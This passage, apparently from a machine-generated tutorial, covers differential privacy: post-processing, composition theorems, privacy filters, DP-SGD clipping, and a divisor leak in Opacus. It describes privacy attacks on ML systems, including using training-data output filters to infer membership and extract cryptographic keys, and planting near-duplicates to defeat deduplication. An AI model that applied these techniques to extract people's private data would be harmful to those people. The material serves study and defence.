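| "Probably D′" | 0.2475 | 0.7425 |
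| "Certainly D′" | 0 | 0.01 |

Under D, the loss exceeds ln 3 only for "certainly D", which has probability 0.01, so the mechanism meets the probabilistic definition. Merging the first two answers into a single answer, "D", gives it probability 0.7525 under D and 0.2475 under D′, a ratio of 3.04. The loss now exceeds ln 3 with probability 0.7525, although merging only discards information. The standard definition still holds, because 3 × 0.2475 + 0.01 = 0.7525. Replacing every negative count with 0 also merges outputs, and *Optimum Noise Mechanism for Differentially Private Queries in Discrete Finite Sets* (2021) points out that such clamping can change δ under the probabilistic definition.

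### Working with private gradients and weights

In each step of DP-SGD, the training program computes a sum of clipped gradients from the private data and adds noise to it. The rest of the step is post-processing. The next step reads the data again to compute gradients at the new parameters, which incurs additional privacy loss. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2025), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, note that many private algorithms share this design, in which a simple mechanism releases an intermediate quantity and the algorithm solves the rest of the problem from that quantity alone.

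The developer can therefore choose the update rule freely. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of each gradient entry and of its square, and use them to set a separate step size for each parameter. Neither method weakens the privacy guarantee if it uses only the noisy gradients. Averaging the squares of the raw gradients in Adam would break the guarantee, because noise is added only to the clipped sum. Dividing that noisy sum by the batch size preserves the guarantee only if the batch size does not depend on the data.

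Checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that a developer saves during training, are also computed from the noisy gradients, so averaging the last ten, for example, doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee and can smooth out some of the noise. The developer can then compress the model by rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4, by deleting the smallest parameters, or by training a smaller model to imitate its answers to public questions. Some compression methods use sample texts to decide how to round, and those texts must not come from the private data.

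Publishing the weights adds no privacy loss either. Anyone can download VaultGemma, and the guarantee stays the same however many questions they ask it. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an alternative in which the company keeps an ordinary model secret and adds noise to each of its predictions. Every answer is then a new release from the private data, so the company must limit the number of questions or accept a growing privacy loss.

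Further training on other data leaves the original guarantee intact. If a clinic fine-tuned VaultGemma on its own letters without privacy protection, Google's guarantee would still hold for the sequences in Google's corpus, but it would not cover the letters. If one of the letters was also in the corpus, Google's guarantee would no longer limit what the new model reveals about it, because the fine-tuning would have used it again without protection.

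Post-processing can sometimes strengthen a guarantee. *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) gives a randomized step that turns an (ε, δ) result into one with 2ε and δ = 0. The result stays accurate only if the original δ was tiny. For a result that fits in ten bits, at ε = 1, the proof requires δ below about 10⁻³⁹.

### Releasing only the final model

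A training run produces a sequence of models, and the developer usually publishes only the last. Steinke treats this as post-processing the output of a mechanism that releases the whole sequence, with a function f that keeps only the last model. If the whole sequence satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then, by the theorem, so does the last model.

The usual privacy calculation for DP-SGD relies on this argument. It computes the total privacy loss to an observer who sees the noisy gradient at every step, and the developer then reports that total for the final model. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps, and the ε of 2 reported for its published weights would also cover the 99,999 earlier versions if Google published them.

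A private final output does not make the outputs before it private. Suppose a program prints the exact number of patients with a disease, then prints the same number with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The second output is private on its own, but the two together are not. A developer whose proof covers only the final model must therefore keep the training checkpoints secret.

### Steps that read the data again

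The most common mistake in training is probably using private validation data to decide when to stop. Validation data are examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses to measure accuracy. Suppose the validation set contains 1,000 patients' records, and training stops once the model gets 900 of them right. If, leaving out one patient, the model gets 899 of the other 999 right, that patient's record determines whether training stops. The published model depends on that decision, and no noise hides the record's influence.

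A public validation set avoids the problem. The developer can also base the decision on numbers that are already private, as *MammothDP* (2026) does for boosted decision trees, a type of model that adds small trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. Its stopping rule uses only noisy gradient sums, so it adds no privacy loss. But a run that stops after 200 of a planned 500 trees still has the guarantee for 500, because differential privacy describes the procedure before it runs, and for some pair of neighbouring datasets the rule might never stop training early. The developer can use the rest of the budget for other private analyses of the same data, provided that a procedure called a privacy filter halts all work when the total privacy loss reaches the original limit.

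If accuracy must be checked on private validation data, the check itself needs noise and uses part of the privacy budget. Räisä and colleagues designed such a check for analysts who start with a very noisy result and remove noise until it is accurate enough. The final ε then depends on the data, so the standard definition does not apply. They showed that one earlier definition for this setting is not immune to post-processing, for the same reason as probabilistic differential privacy, and proved that their own definition is immune. They used the method to generate artificial data and to fine-tune an image classifier, lowering the noise each time until the result reached a target accuracy on a private validation set.

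Output filters are a less obvious case. Some companies check a model's answers against its training data and block any that copy a passage. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that such a filter allows almost perfect membership inference. The attacker gets the model to write out a text, for example by asking it to repeat one, and sees whether the filter blocks it. The researchers used this method to find the exact cutoff date of the training data behind GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They also extracted private cryptographic keys from the training set of a public language model. An attacker who knows how a secret begins can try possible continuations and see which ones the filter blocks, so the attack works even if the model has not memorized the secret.

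A filter that blocks text found in the training data blocks a given text with probability 1 if it is in the data and 0 if it is not. The inequality in the definition of differential privacy then becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which holds only if δ = 1, whatever the value of ε. If a company put such a filter in front of VaultGemma, using Google's corpus, its service would lose the guarantee entirely. A filter that blocks anything shaped like a phone number does not use the corpus, so it leaves the guarantee intact.

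Retrieval has the same effect. Many assistants search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the model's input. If a hospital fine-tunes a model privately on patients' letters and then lets it search those letters, the model can quote a letter word for word. The fine-tuning's ε does not cover the search. To protect the letters, the hospital would have to add noise to the answers and count the privacy loss from each one.

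The theorem also does not cover steps before the private computation. Removing duplicates from the training data lowers the number of units that one text occupies, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that it can also invalidate the guarantee. Suppose an attacker plants 100 images, each similar enough to count as a duplicate of a target image but not of the others. The program keeps all 100 if the target is absent, but deletes the whole group, or all but one, if it is present. One person's image therefore changes about 100 training examples, and the group rule raises ε from 2 to about 200. Exact matching is safer because, if the program removes only identical texts and keeps one copy of each, adding a text to the collection adds at most one text to the training set.

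Debenedetti and colleagues also showed that tokenizers built from training text can reveal rare words in it. This is why VaultGemma's tokenizer is an exception to the model's privacy guarantee.

### A count of −3

Suppose a hospital adds Laplace noise to its count of patients with a rare disease before publishing it, using ε = 0.5. The noise has scale 2, and the result is −3. If the true count is 0, the result will be −3 or lower about 11% of the time. The hospital replaces the −3 with 0, a step that Fioretto and colleagues describe as common in practice.

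Replacing negative noisy counts with 0 does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The hospital then publishes 0 whenever the noisy count is 0 or below, which has a probability of 50% if there are no patients and 30.3% if there is one. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.5, or about 1.65, the maximum the guarantee allows.

It does introduce bias. Laplace noise is as likely to be negative as positive, so its errors cancel out on average. Setting negative values to 0 removes some of the negative errors and leaves all the positive ones. In *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021), McGlinchey and Mason give the average published value for a true count q and noise of scale b as

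q + (b/2) · e^(−q/b)

For b = 2 this gives the following.

| True count | Average published count | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 10.01 | 0.01 |

Setting negative counts to zero halves the average size of the error for a single empty category, from 2 to 1. Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto (2020), in *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy*, prove a general version of this: when the possible true answers form a convex set, as the non-negative numbers do, moving a noisy answer to the nearest possible one improves accuracy. But the correction can make the sum of many small counts less accurate. If 10,000 categories are all empty, the published counts add up to about 10,000 patients, when the true total is zero. Without the correction, the sum would typically be off by about 280.

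The bias also favours some groups over others, because it inflates small counts and barely affects large ones. In *Post-processing of Differentially Private Data*, Zhu, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck show that post-processing can affect groups unequally when governments use data such as census counts to allocate resources.

McGlinchey and Mason prove that no method of post-processing Laplace-noised counts into non-negative values is unbiased for every true count. They also examine drawing the noise again until the result is non-negative. Each new draw adds noise to the true count, so it uses the data again, and their proof guarantees only 2ε for this method. To get back to ε = 0.5, the hospital would have to double the noise, and the bias for an empty category would be 4, compared with 1 when negative counts are replaced with 0. It is better to replace −3 with 0 in the published table and release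 the original noisy counts alongside it for anyone who needs to compute totals. Releasing both gives the same privacy guarantee as releasing the noisy counts alone.

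## Adding up privacy loss over many releases

An employer that pays for its staff's health care may receive regular summary statistics, such as the number of employees in treatment for cancer. If that number is 14 on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and one new employee started on Tuesday, the employer can infer that the new employee probably has cancer. Steinke uses a similar example to show that two figures together can expose a person even if neither does alone.

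Suppose the insurer adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to each count, which gives ε = 0.5 per count. The difference between Monday's and Tuesday's counts then has noise with a standard deviation of 4, which hides a true rise of 1. But the insurer publishes a new count every working day. After 125 counts without the new employee and 125 with, the employer can compare the two averages, and the noise in that comparison has a standard deviation of only 0.36. If nobody else's treatment started or ended, the rise of 1 is easy to see. Anyone who publishes more than once therefore needs a rule for calculating the privacy guarantee of all the releases together. Researchers call such rules composition theorems.

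### Why k-anonymity fails

Older protections have no such rule. Under k-anonymity, the data holder coarsens the details that outsiders might know, such as age and zip code, until every record matches at least k − 1 others on those details. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an example with two hospitals in one city. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and recently visited both. Four records in the first hospital's table match her, and their conditions are AIDS, heart disease and viral infections. Six records match in the second hospital's table, and their conditions are AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears on both lists, so the employer learns that Alice has it, even though one table is 4-anonymous and the other is 6-anonymous.

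To measure how often this works, Ganta and colleagues drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common from each of two census databases, anonymized each sample separately and tried to infer people's occupations. At k = 5, the attack found the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one database and about 60% in the other, which had many more occupation codes. It narrowed the occupation to four or fewer possibilities for more than 60% and about 95% respectively. These figures assume that the attacker can tell which group of records a person belongs to. For one anonymization method, a simple heuristic identified the right group for about 70% of people.

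A larger k made the attack less successful, as did stricter variants of k-anonymity that require variety among the sensitive values in each group. These variants still leaked a lot of information, since two varied lists may have only one entry in common. Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in the schemes, whose designers considered only a single release. But a hospital cannot know what other organizations will publish about its patients.

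### Basic composition

Differential privacy does not need that knowledge. Let M₁, …, Mₖ be mechanisms with parameters ε₁, …, εₖ, and let each draw its own random numbers. The probability of seeing a particular series of outputs y₁, …, yₖ is then the product of the separate probabilities, so for neighbouring datasets D and D′

Pr[y₁, …, yₖ | D] / Pr[y₁, …, yₖ | D′] = (Pr[y₁ | D] / Pr[y₁ | D′]) · … · (Pr[yₖ | D] / Pr[yₖ | D′]) ≤ e^(ε₁) · … · e^(εₖ) = e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ)

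Together, the releases satisfy differential privacy with an ε equal to the sum of their individual ε values. Any δ values add up too. If two hospitals each publish statistics at ε = 0.5, a patient of both has a joint guarantee of ε = 1, even if the hospitals do not coordinate. In the insurer's case, the new employee appears in 125 counts at ε = 0.5 each, for a total of 62.5, which gives no protection. This is consistent with what the employer could do by averaging.

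Steinke shows that the sum of the ε values is exact for pure differential privacy (δ = 0). Suppose 1,000 counts each include the target, and each gets its own Laplace noise with parameter ε. If all 1,000 noise values are positive, the output is e^(1000ε) times as likely with the target's record as without it, so no smaller total would hold. But this happens with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a guarantee that ignores events this rare can have a much smaller total ε.

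### Privacy loss as a random quantity

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under D to its probability under D′. If D is the true dataset, the loss is positive when the output is evidence for D and negative when it is evidence for D′. The loss is random because the output is random, and the total loss of several independent releases is the sum of their losses.

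The coin-flip survey about cheating shows how losses can cancel. Suppose the interviewer asks the same question twice and the respondent flips new coins each time. A respondent who has cheated answers "yes" twice with probability 9/16, once with probability 6/16, and never with probability 1/16. For a respondent who has not cheated, the probabilities of two and zero "yes" answers are swapped. Each "yes" adds ln 3 to the privacy loss and each "no" subtracts ln 3, so the total is 2 ln 3, 0 or −2 ln 3. The basic rule gives 2 ln 3, but in 37.5% of cases the two answers cancel and the interviewer learns nothing about whether the respondent cheated.

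When ε is small, positive and negative losses mostly cancel. For the same kind of randomized response at ε = 0.01, the loss is +0.01 with probability 0.5025 and −0.01 with probability 0.4975, so the average loss is only about 0.00005, or ε²/2. Steinke proves that the average loss of any ε-private mechanism is at most ε²/2. The average stays this small because the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 under both datasets, so if some outputs are likelier under D, others must be less likely.

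Over k releases that are each ε-differentially private, the average total privacy loss is at most kε²/2, and its standard deviation is at most about ε√k. For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01, these bounds are 0.05 and 0.32, while the largest possible loss is 10. A total loss near 10 would require a loss close to the maximum of 0.01 on almost every release.

### Advanced composition

To turn this into a guarantee, one has to bound the chance that the total loss Z exceeds some level ε_total. The central limit theorem suggests treating Z as a bell curve, but its error can be as large as about 1/√k, which is 0.03 for 1,000 releases and useless when δ should be 10⁻⁶. Steinke's proof instead uses the average of e^(tZ), where t is any positive number. For one ε-private release this average is at most e^(t(t+1)ε²/2). For independent releases the averages multiply, so for k of them the limit is e^(t(t+1)kε²/2).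 A quantity that is never negative can exceed a given level only as often as its average allows, which gives

Pr[Z > ε_total] ≤ exp(t(t+1)kε²/2 − t·ε_total)

Choosing the best t and setting the right-hand side equal to a small number δ′ gives

ε_total = ε·√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε²/2

If the total privacy loss over k releases exceeds ε_total with probability at most δ′, the releases together are (ε_total, δ′)-private. If each release also has its own δ, they are together (ε_total, kδ + δ′)-private.

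Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved the first theorem of this kind in 2010. Theirs has a slightly larger last term:

ε_total = √(2k ln(1/δ′))·ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 166.2 × 0.01 = 1.66 and the second is 0.10, for a total of 1.76, compared with 10 under the basic rule. Steinke's version gives 1.71. With a total budget of 1.76, an analyst can answer 1,000 counting queries with Laplace noise of scale 100 each. The basic rule would require a scale of about 570.

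The gain comes from the square root, so it needs many releases with a small ε. At ε = 0.01, the basic rule gives the smaller total up to 28 releases. When ε is above ln 2, or about 0.69, the 2010 formula never gives a smaller total than the basic rule, because its last term alone exceeds kε. The analyst can calculate both totals and report the smaller.

For many queries, square-root growth is also the best possible. Steinke presents a proof, originally by Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, that no (ε, δ)-private algorithm can publish the averages of k yes-or-no attributes of a dataset with a typical error that grows more slowly than √k. This limit holds until the error is so large that the answers are worthless. The proof shows that averages that are too accurate correlate with the individual records, and an attacker can use the correlation for membership inference.

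With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss from each release follows a normal distribution. The total over many releases does too, so it can be calculated without approximation. This is why 10,000 diagnosis counts needed only 100 times the noise of one count. For a training run whose steps add Gaussian noise, using this distribution can give a tighter bound on the total privacy loss than any rule that starts from ε and δ alone.

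### Optimal composition

The advanced rule comes from an inequality, so it leaves some slack. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) removed that slack. The proof uses the worst-case mechanism from the previous section, the four-outcome answer to "D or D′?" that post-processing can turn into any (ε, δ)-private mechanism. Post-processing k independent answers can therefore reproduce any series of k such mechanisms, so no series reveals more than the k answers do.

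The rest is counting. With probability 1 − (1 − δ)^k, at least one answer is certain and the secret is out. Otherwise, some number ℓ of the k answers are correct and the total loss is (2ℓ − k)ε, because each wrong answer cancels a correct one. Each answer is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so ℓ follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k flips of a slightly biased coin. For any chosen ε_total, let

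S = the sum over ℓ of Pr[ℓ] · max(0, 1 − e^(ε_total − (2ℓ−k)ε))

Outcomes with a loss below ε_total contribute nothing to S, and the others contribute according to how far they exceed it. The exact guarantee is δ_total = 1 − (1 − δ)^k · (1 − S). An analyst can evaluate it for many values of ε_total and report any of the resulting pairs. For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, the pairs range from ε_total = 10 with δ_total = 0 to ε_total = 0 with δ_total of about 0.13.

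The table compares the three rules for releases that each have ε = 0.01 and δ = 0. The last two columns allow a total δ of 10⁻⁶.

| Releases | Basic | Advanced (2010) | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.76 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.26 | 4.89 |

For 100 or more releases, the optimal composition rule gives a total privacy loss 22% to 27% lower here than advanced composition does. Murtagh and Vadhan found savings of 30 to 40% in their own tests.

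Real projects rarely give every release the same ε. A hospital may want an accurate count of patients but accept a rough count for each rare disease. Murtagh and Vadhan extended the exact formula to this case, but the extended formula is much harder to compute. The total loss of k releases can take only k + 1 values when every ε is equal, but when they differ, every subset of correct answers may give a different total. For 100 releases, there are about 10³⁰ subsets.

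They proved that computing the true ε exactly is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. An efficient exact algorithm therefore probably doesn't exist, even when every δ is zero and the ε values add up to a small constant. Their approximation algorithm gets as close to the true ε as the user wants, with a tiny adjustment to δ, and its running time grows as a modest power of the number of releases. They built it into a tool that lets researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish about a dataset.

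"Optimal" here means the best possible given only the ε and δ of each release. The true guarantee is stronger when the mechanisms leak less than the worst-case mechanism with the same ε and δ, as Gaussian noise does.

### Queries chosen along the way

The releases considered so far could all have been planned in advance, but analysts usually look at one result before choosing the next query. Each training step also builds on earlier results, because it computes gradients at parameters that depend on the noise in all the earlier steps.

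The composition rules still hold when later queries depend on earlier outputs. If the second query depends on the first output y₁, the probability of the pair is Pr[y₁] · Pr[y₂ | y₁]. For every fixed y₁, the second mechanism is still ε₂-private, so the second ratio is still at most e^(ε₂) and the proof still works. Kairouz and colleagues model the strongest version of this dependence as a game. In each round, an attacker chooses a private mechanism and two neighbouring datasets, which can differ from those in earlier rounds, and receives the mechanism's output on one of the two. A hidden bit, fixed for the whole game, determines whether that is always the dataset with the target's record or always the one without it. The optimal rule holds in this game too. Its worst case is a fixed series of mechanisms, so the attacker gains nothing from adapting.

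This kind of adaptive choice lets the analyst pick the next question, but the analyst must still fix the ε of each release beforehand. This limits someone who finds a promising result after 600 rough queries and wants to use the remaining budget on a single accurate one. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for analysts who set the parameters as they go. A privacy filter starts from a total budget and stops the analysis before a release that would exceed it. A privacy odometer has no budget and gives a running upper limit on the privacy loss.

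With δ = 0, a filter only has to add up the ε values and stop when the next one would take the sum over the budget. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, built a filter that matches the advanced rule. It keeps a running sum of ε² and allows the next release only if

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε²) + ½ · Σε² ≤ ε_budget

where the sums include the next release. With ε_budget = 1.72 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the sum of squares can reach 0.1. An analyst who makes 600 releases at ε = 0.01 uses 0.06 of it. The remaining 0.04 pays for 400 more releases at 0.01, or four at 0.1, or one at 0.2, and the analyst can decide which after seeing the first 600 results.

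An odometer is harder to build because its limit must hold at every moment at once. Otherwise, the analyst could wait until the loss happens to be high and stop there. Whitehouse and colleagues constructed odometers that are either as tight as the advanced rule at one moment chosen in advance or slightly looser than it at all moments.

### The trouble with exact filters

The filter above budgets 1.71 for 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01, but the exact total for a fixed plan is 1.37. Recomputing the exact total before each release and stopping when it would exceed the budget is not a safe way to close this gap, because it does not guarantee the budget. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) proved this independently.

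Mechanisms cannot always be ranked from more to less private. Compare one release at ε = 0.2 with four at ε = 0.1, where each release is the worst case for its ε. The best attack on the single release has a true positive rate up to 10.0 percentage points above its false positive rate. For the four releases the gap is at most 7.5 points, so they look safer by this measure. But with probability 7.6% the four produce a combined output that is e^0.4 times as likely with the target's record as without it, while the ratio for the single release never exceeds e^0.2. An analyst who has already seen one output can choose whichever continuation adds more to the evidence from that output. The resulting procedure can be less private than either plan fixed in advance, even though each branch passed the filter's check.

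Tran and colleagues found a counterexample made entirely of the noisy, randomly sampled steps that private training uses. So a developer who wants to adjust the noise level during training in response to the model's performance cannot simply rely on the exact calculation for fixed schedules. Filters that add up a simpler measure, such as ε, Rényi parameters or Gaussian parameters, remain valid. Regehr and colleagues proved that, apart from some degenerate mechanisms, the exact filter stays within every possible budget only if, for any two combinations of the permitted releases, one is at least as private as the other against every attack. Few realistic sets of mechanisms meet this condition.

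Regehr and colleagues show that the failure is limited. An exact filter with an (ε, δ) budget still gives differential privacy, with both parameters larger by a factor that grows only as a power of the logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. But they do not show that this factor is 1, so an analyst who has promised ε = 2 still needs a filter proven to guarantee ε = 2.

*Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) counts the privacy loss of the outputs that actually occurred instead of the worst-case loss of each mechanism. Since most runs have a total loss far below the limit, this could allow more queries. However, the stopping time then depends on the realised loss, so it reveals something about the data. The paper's filter accounts for this leakage too and is proven to satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

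### Several systems at once

Some private systems answer a series of questions, keeping some secret random state between replies. If two organizations run such systems on data about the same people, an analyst can alternate between them, using a reply from one to frame a question to the other.

Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, asked whether the composition rules still hold when an analyst interleaves queries to several systems. This was in doubt because some cryptographic protocols that are secure when run one after another become insecure when an attacker interleaves them. Vadhan and Wang proved that the optimal rule still holds for systems with δ = 0, but could prove only a weaker bound for systems with δ > 0. Their proof of the weaker bound replaces D with D′ in one system at a time, just as the group rule removes one record at a time, and it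 multiplies δ by the same factor, (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For ten systems at ε = 0.5, this factor is 227, compared with 10 under the basic rule.

Later proofs closed this gap. Regehr and colleagues report that interleaving adds no privacy loss under any of the common forms of differential privacy, because anything an analyst can learn this way could also be obtained by post-processing the results of ordinary composition.

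### Fresh noise for every release

All these rules assume that each release draws its random numbers independently of the others. The assumption is easy to overlook because each release can look private by itself. Suppose a hospital publishes a count f(D) plus Laplace noise N, and then publishes N. The first release has the usual guarantee, and the second has ε = 0 because N does not depend on the patients' data. The basic rule would give the pair the same ε as the first release alone, yet anyone can subtract N from the first release and get f(D) exactly.

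The proof fails where it multiplies the ratios. Once the noisy count y₁ is public, N must equal y₁ − f(D), so the second output depends entirely on the data.

A hospital could reveal N by accident if it publishes its random seed, the number from which a program generates its whole series of random numbers. Researchers often publish the seed with their code so that others can reproduce their results, but anyone with both can regenerate N.

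Reusing a seed is just as bad. If the insurer's program restarts every morning with the same seed, it adds the same noise N to Monday's count of 14 and Tuesday's count of 15. The employer then sees two noisy figures that differ by exactly 1, the true change in the count. Publishing Monday's noisy figure again on Tuesday would have been harmless, since copying an output is post-processing.

Releases can safely share noise if the privacy proof treats them as one large release. Some training methods use this to correlate noise between steps and improve accuracy. Without such a proof, the data holder should generate new noise for each release from a secret, unpredictable source.

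## Training a neural network with clipped and noisy gradients

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) grew out of earlier methods that add noise to the gradient at every step. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate published one in 2013, and Bassily, Smith and Thakurta analysed another in 2014. Both relied on losses whose gradients have a known maximum length, which neural networks lack. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set a maximum by shortening any gradient that exceeded it, and also introduced a much tighter bound on the total privacy loss.

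A developer could instead train normally and add noise once, to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody knows a useful limit on how far one example can move the final parameters of a neural network, and noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless. It is much easier to limit one example's influence on a single training step.

### The algorithm

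Before training, the developer fixes a sampling probability q, a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, a divisor L (usually the expected batch size), a learning rate and a number of steps T. The program then repeats the following steps.

| Step | What the program does | Why the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | Picks each example with probability q and keeps the choice secret | Random sampling strengthens the guarantee, as the next section explains |
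| Differentiate | Computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch | These are raw private values, and the program never releases them |
| Clip | Replaces g with g / max(1, length of g / C) | One example can now change the sum by at most C |
| Add noise | Sums the clipped gradients and adds normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate | Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C |
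| Divide | Divides the noisy sum by L | Post-processing, if L is a fixed public number |
| Update | Moves the parameters against the result, scaled by the learning rate | Post-processing |
| Repeat | Starts again at the new parameters with fresh noise | Adaptive composition over T steps |

The clipping rule leaves a gradient alone if its length is at most C, and otherwise shrinks it to length C without changing its direction.

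Many developers already clip gradients to keep ordinary training stable, but they clip the average over the batch, which is far less effective for privacy. One example could reverse the direction of an average clipped to length C, a change of 2C. If the program instead clips each example's gradient to length C before averaging, adding or removing one example changes the average over a batch of 600 by at most C/600. Clipping only the average would therefore require 1,200 times as much noise for the same privacy.

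### One step with three examples

Suppose a model has two parameters, the batch holds three examples, and C = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients sum to (1.2, −0.2). With σ = 1, the program might draw the noise (0.3, −0.7), which gives (1.5, −0.9). Dividing by L = 3 gives (0.5, −0.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first parameter falls by 0.05 and the second rises by 0.03.

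Suppose an attacker knows examples 2 and 3 and wants to know whether example 1 was in the batch. The attacker multiplies the update back up to (1.5, −0.9). If example 1 was there, the noise was (0.3, −0.7). If it was not, the other two gradients sum to (0.6, −1) and the noise was (0.9, 0.1). The shorter noise vector is more likely, by a factor of e^((0.82 − 0.58)/2), or about 1.13, so the attacker learns almost nothing from this output. Other noise draws would reveal more. For an example that is certain to be in the batch, one step with σ = 1 satisfies ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Real training runs rely on random sampling to lower ε.

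Abadi and colleagues tested the method on two standard image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they reached 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, compared with 98.3% for a similar network without privacy. On CIFAR-10 they reached 67%, 70% and 73% at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with about 80% without privacy. For CIFAR-10 they had first trained part of the network on a similar image set, which they treated as public. The private models did almost as well on new images as on their training images, as expected if no single image has much influence.

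### What the program may divide by

Dividing the noisy sum is post-processing only if the divisor does not depend on the data. Developers can easily overlook this because the divisor looks like a harmless scaling factor.

The divisor L also scales the noise, which can leak the dataset's size. When every gradient is zero, the update is pure noise with standard deviation σC/L in each coordinate. If L is the dataset size times q, adding one person makes this noise slightly smaller. An attacker can estimate the standard deviation from the update's n coordinates, one per model parameter, with a relative error of about 1/√(2n). With 100 parameters the error is 7%. The noise differs by 25% between datasets of 4 and 5 people, so the attacker can usually tell which one the program used. Raising σ does not help, because it scales the noise equally in both cases.

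Wang, Cui and colleagues (*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, 2026) analysed this error for datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one example. They proved that, if the program divides by the expected batch size N·q, where N is the dataset size, the privacy guarantee they derived for a single step vanishes as the number of parameters grows. The usual calculation ignores the division and gives the same ε for a model of any size. They also ran single-step attacks on the training code of four published methods, with datasets of 4 and 5 images and 10,000 trials each, and all four leaked more than the usual calculation allows. Because the tests used tiny datasets and a large σ that makes the gap easy to see, they show that the error exists but don't measure its size in an ordinary run.

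Wang and colleagues also read the code of Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD. In the 1.5 releases, the latest they examined, the default setting divides by N·q rounded down to a whole number. An earlier audit had measured an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset where the library reported about 1.2, but had found no gap on large datasets. Rounding hides the problem for most dataset sizes. At q = 0.005, going from 140,100 to 140,101 people leaves the divisor at 700, but going from 140,199 to 140,200 raises it to 701, a change of one part in 700. With a model of 1,485,217 parameters, an attacker can measure the size of the noise to within about one part in 1,700. In the simple case with zero gradients, the two possible noise levels are about 2.5 standard errors apart after one step and 35 after 200 steps. Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so one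 such pair is enough to break the claimed guarantee.

The objection does not apply when neighbouring datasets differ by blanking out one example, known as zero-out. Both datasets then have the same size, so N·q is the same for both, rounded or not, and dividing by it is post-processing. The theorem of Wang and colleagues implies this, since it reduces to the usual guarantee whenever the two divisors are equal. VaultGemma's guarantee uses zero-out, so a divisor based on the number of training sequences does not weaken it.

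Even under zero-out, a program that divides by the actual number of examples it drew needs a separate privacy proof. Blanking an example does not change how many the program draws, so the two neighbours no longer have different divisors. But the size of the noise still reveals the batch size, which the usual analysis of random sampling assumes is hidden.

Under add-or-remove, the leak is essentially the size of the dataset, which reveals whether a person is included only to someone who already knows about everybody else. Differential privacy is meant to protect against such an attacker, however, and the leak is easy to fix. The developer can choose the expected batch size L and the sampling rate q as constants in advance, using a noisy count of the dataset if necessary. In Opacus, the developer can also leave the sum of the gradients undivided and include a fixed constant in the learning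 rate.

### Clipping norm and learning rate

Clipping introduces an error that does not average out, because it can bias the gradient in the same direction at every step. The effects of noise tend to cancel over many steps, since noise is equally likely to point in any direction. In the worked step, the original gradients average (1.2, 0.67), while the clipped ones average (0.4, −0.07). The second coordinate changes sign because clipping shrinks example 1's large positive value so much that example 3's negative value outweighs it.

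A larger C reduces this bias but adds more noise, because the noise has standard deviation σC. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients during training. That median comes from the private data, so the developer should either measure it on public data or add noise to it and count the privacy loss.

If C is so small that the program clips almost every gradient, its exact value hardly matters. Every clipped gradient then has length C, so doubling C doubles both the sum and the noise, just as doubling the learning rate would. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) fixed C at 1, checked that it clipped most gradients, and tuned only the learning rate. Auto clipping removes the need to tune C by rescaling every gradient to a length of about 1. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially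 Private Machine Learning* compared it with ordinary clipping on MNIST and found nearly the same accuracy, 98.14% and 98.15%.

Clipping reduces the influence of unusual examples the most, because they tend to have long gradients. This is probably one reason why DP-SGD can amplify biases already present in the data, as Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal point out.

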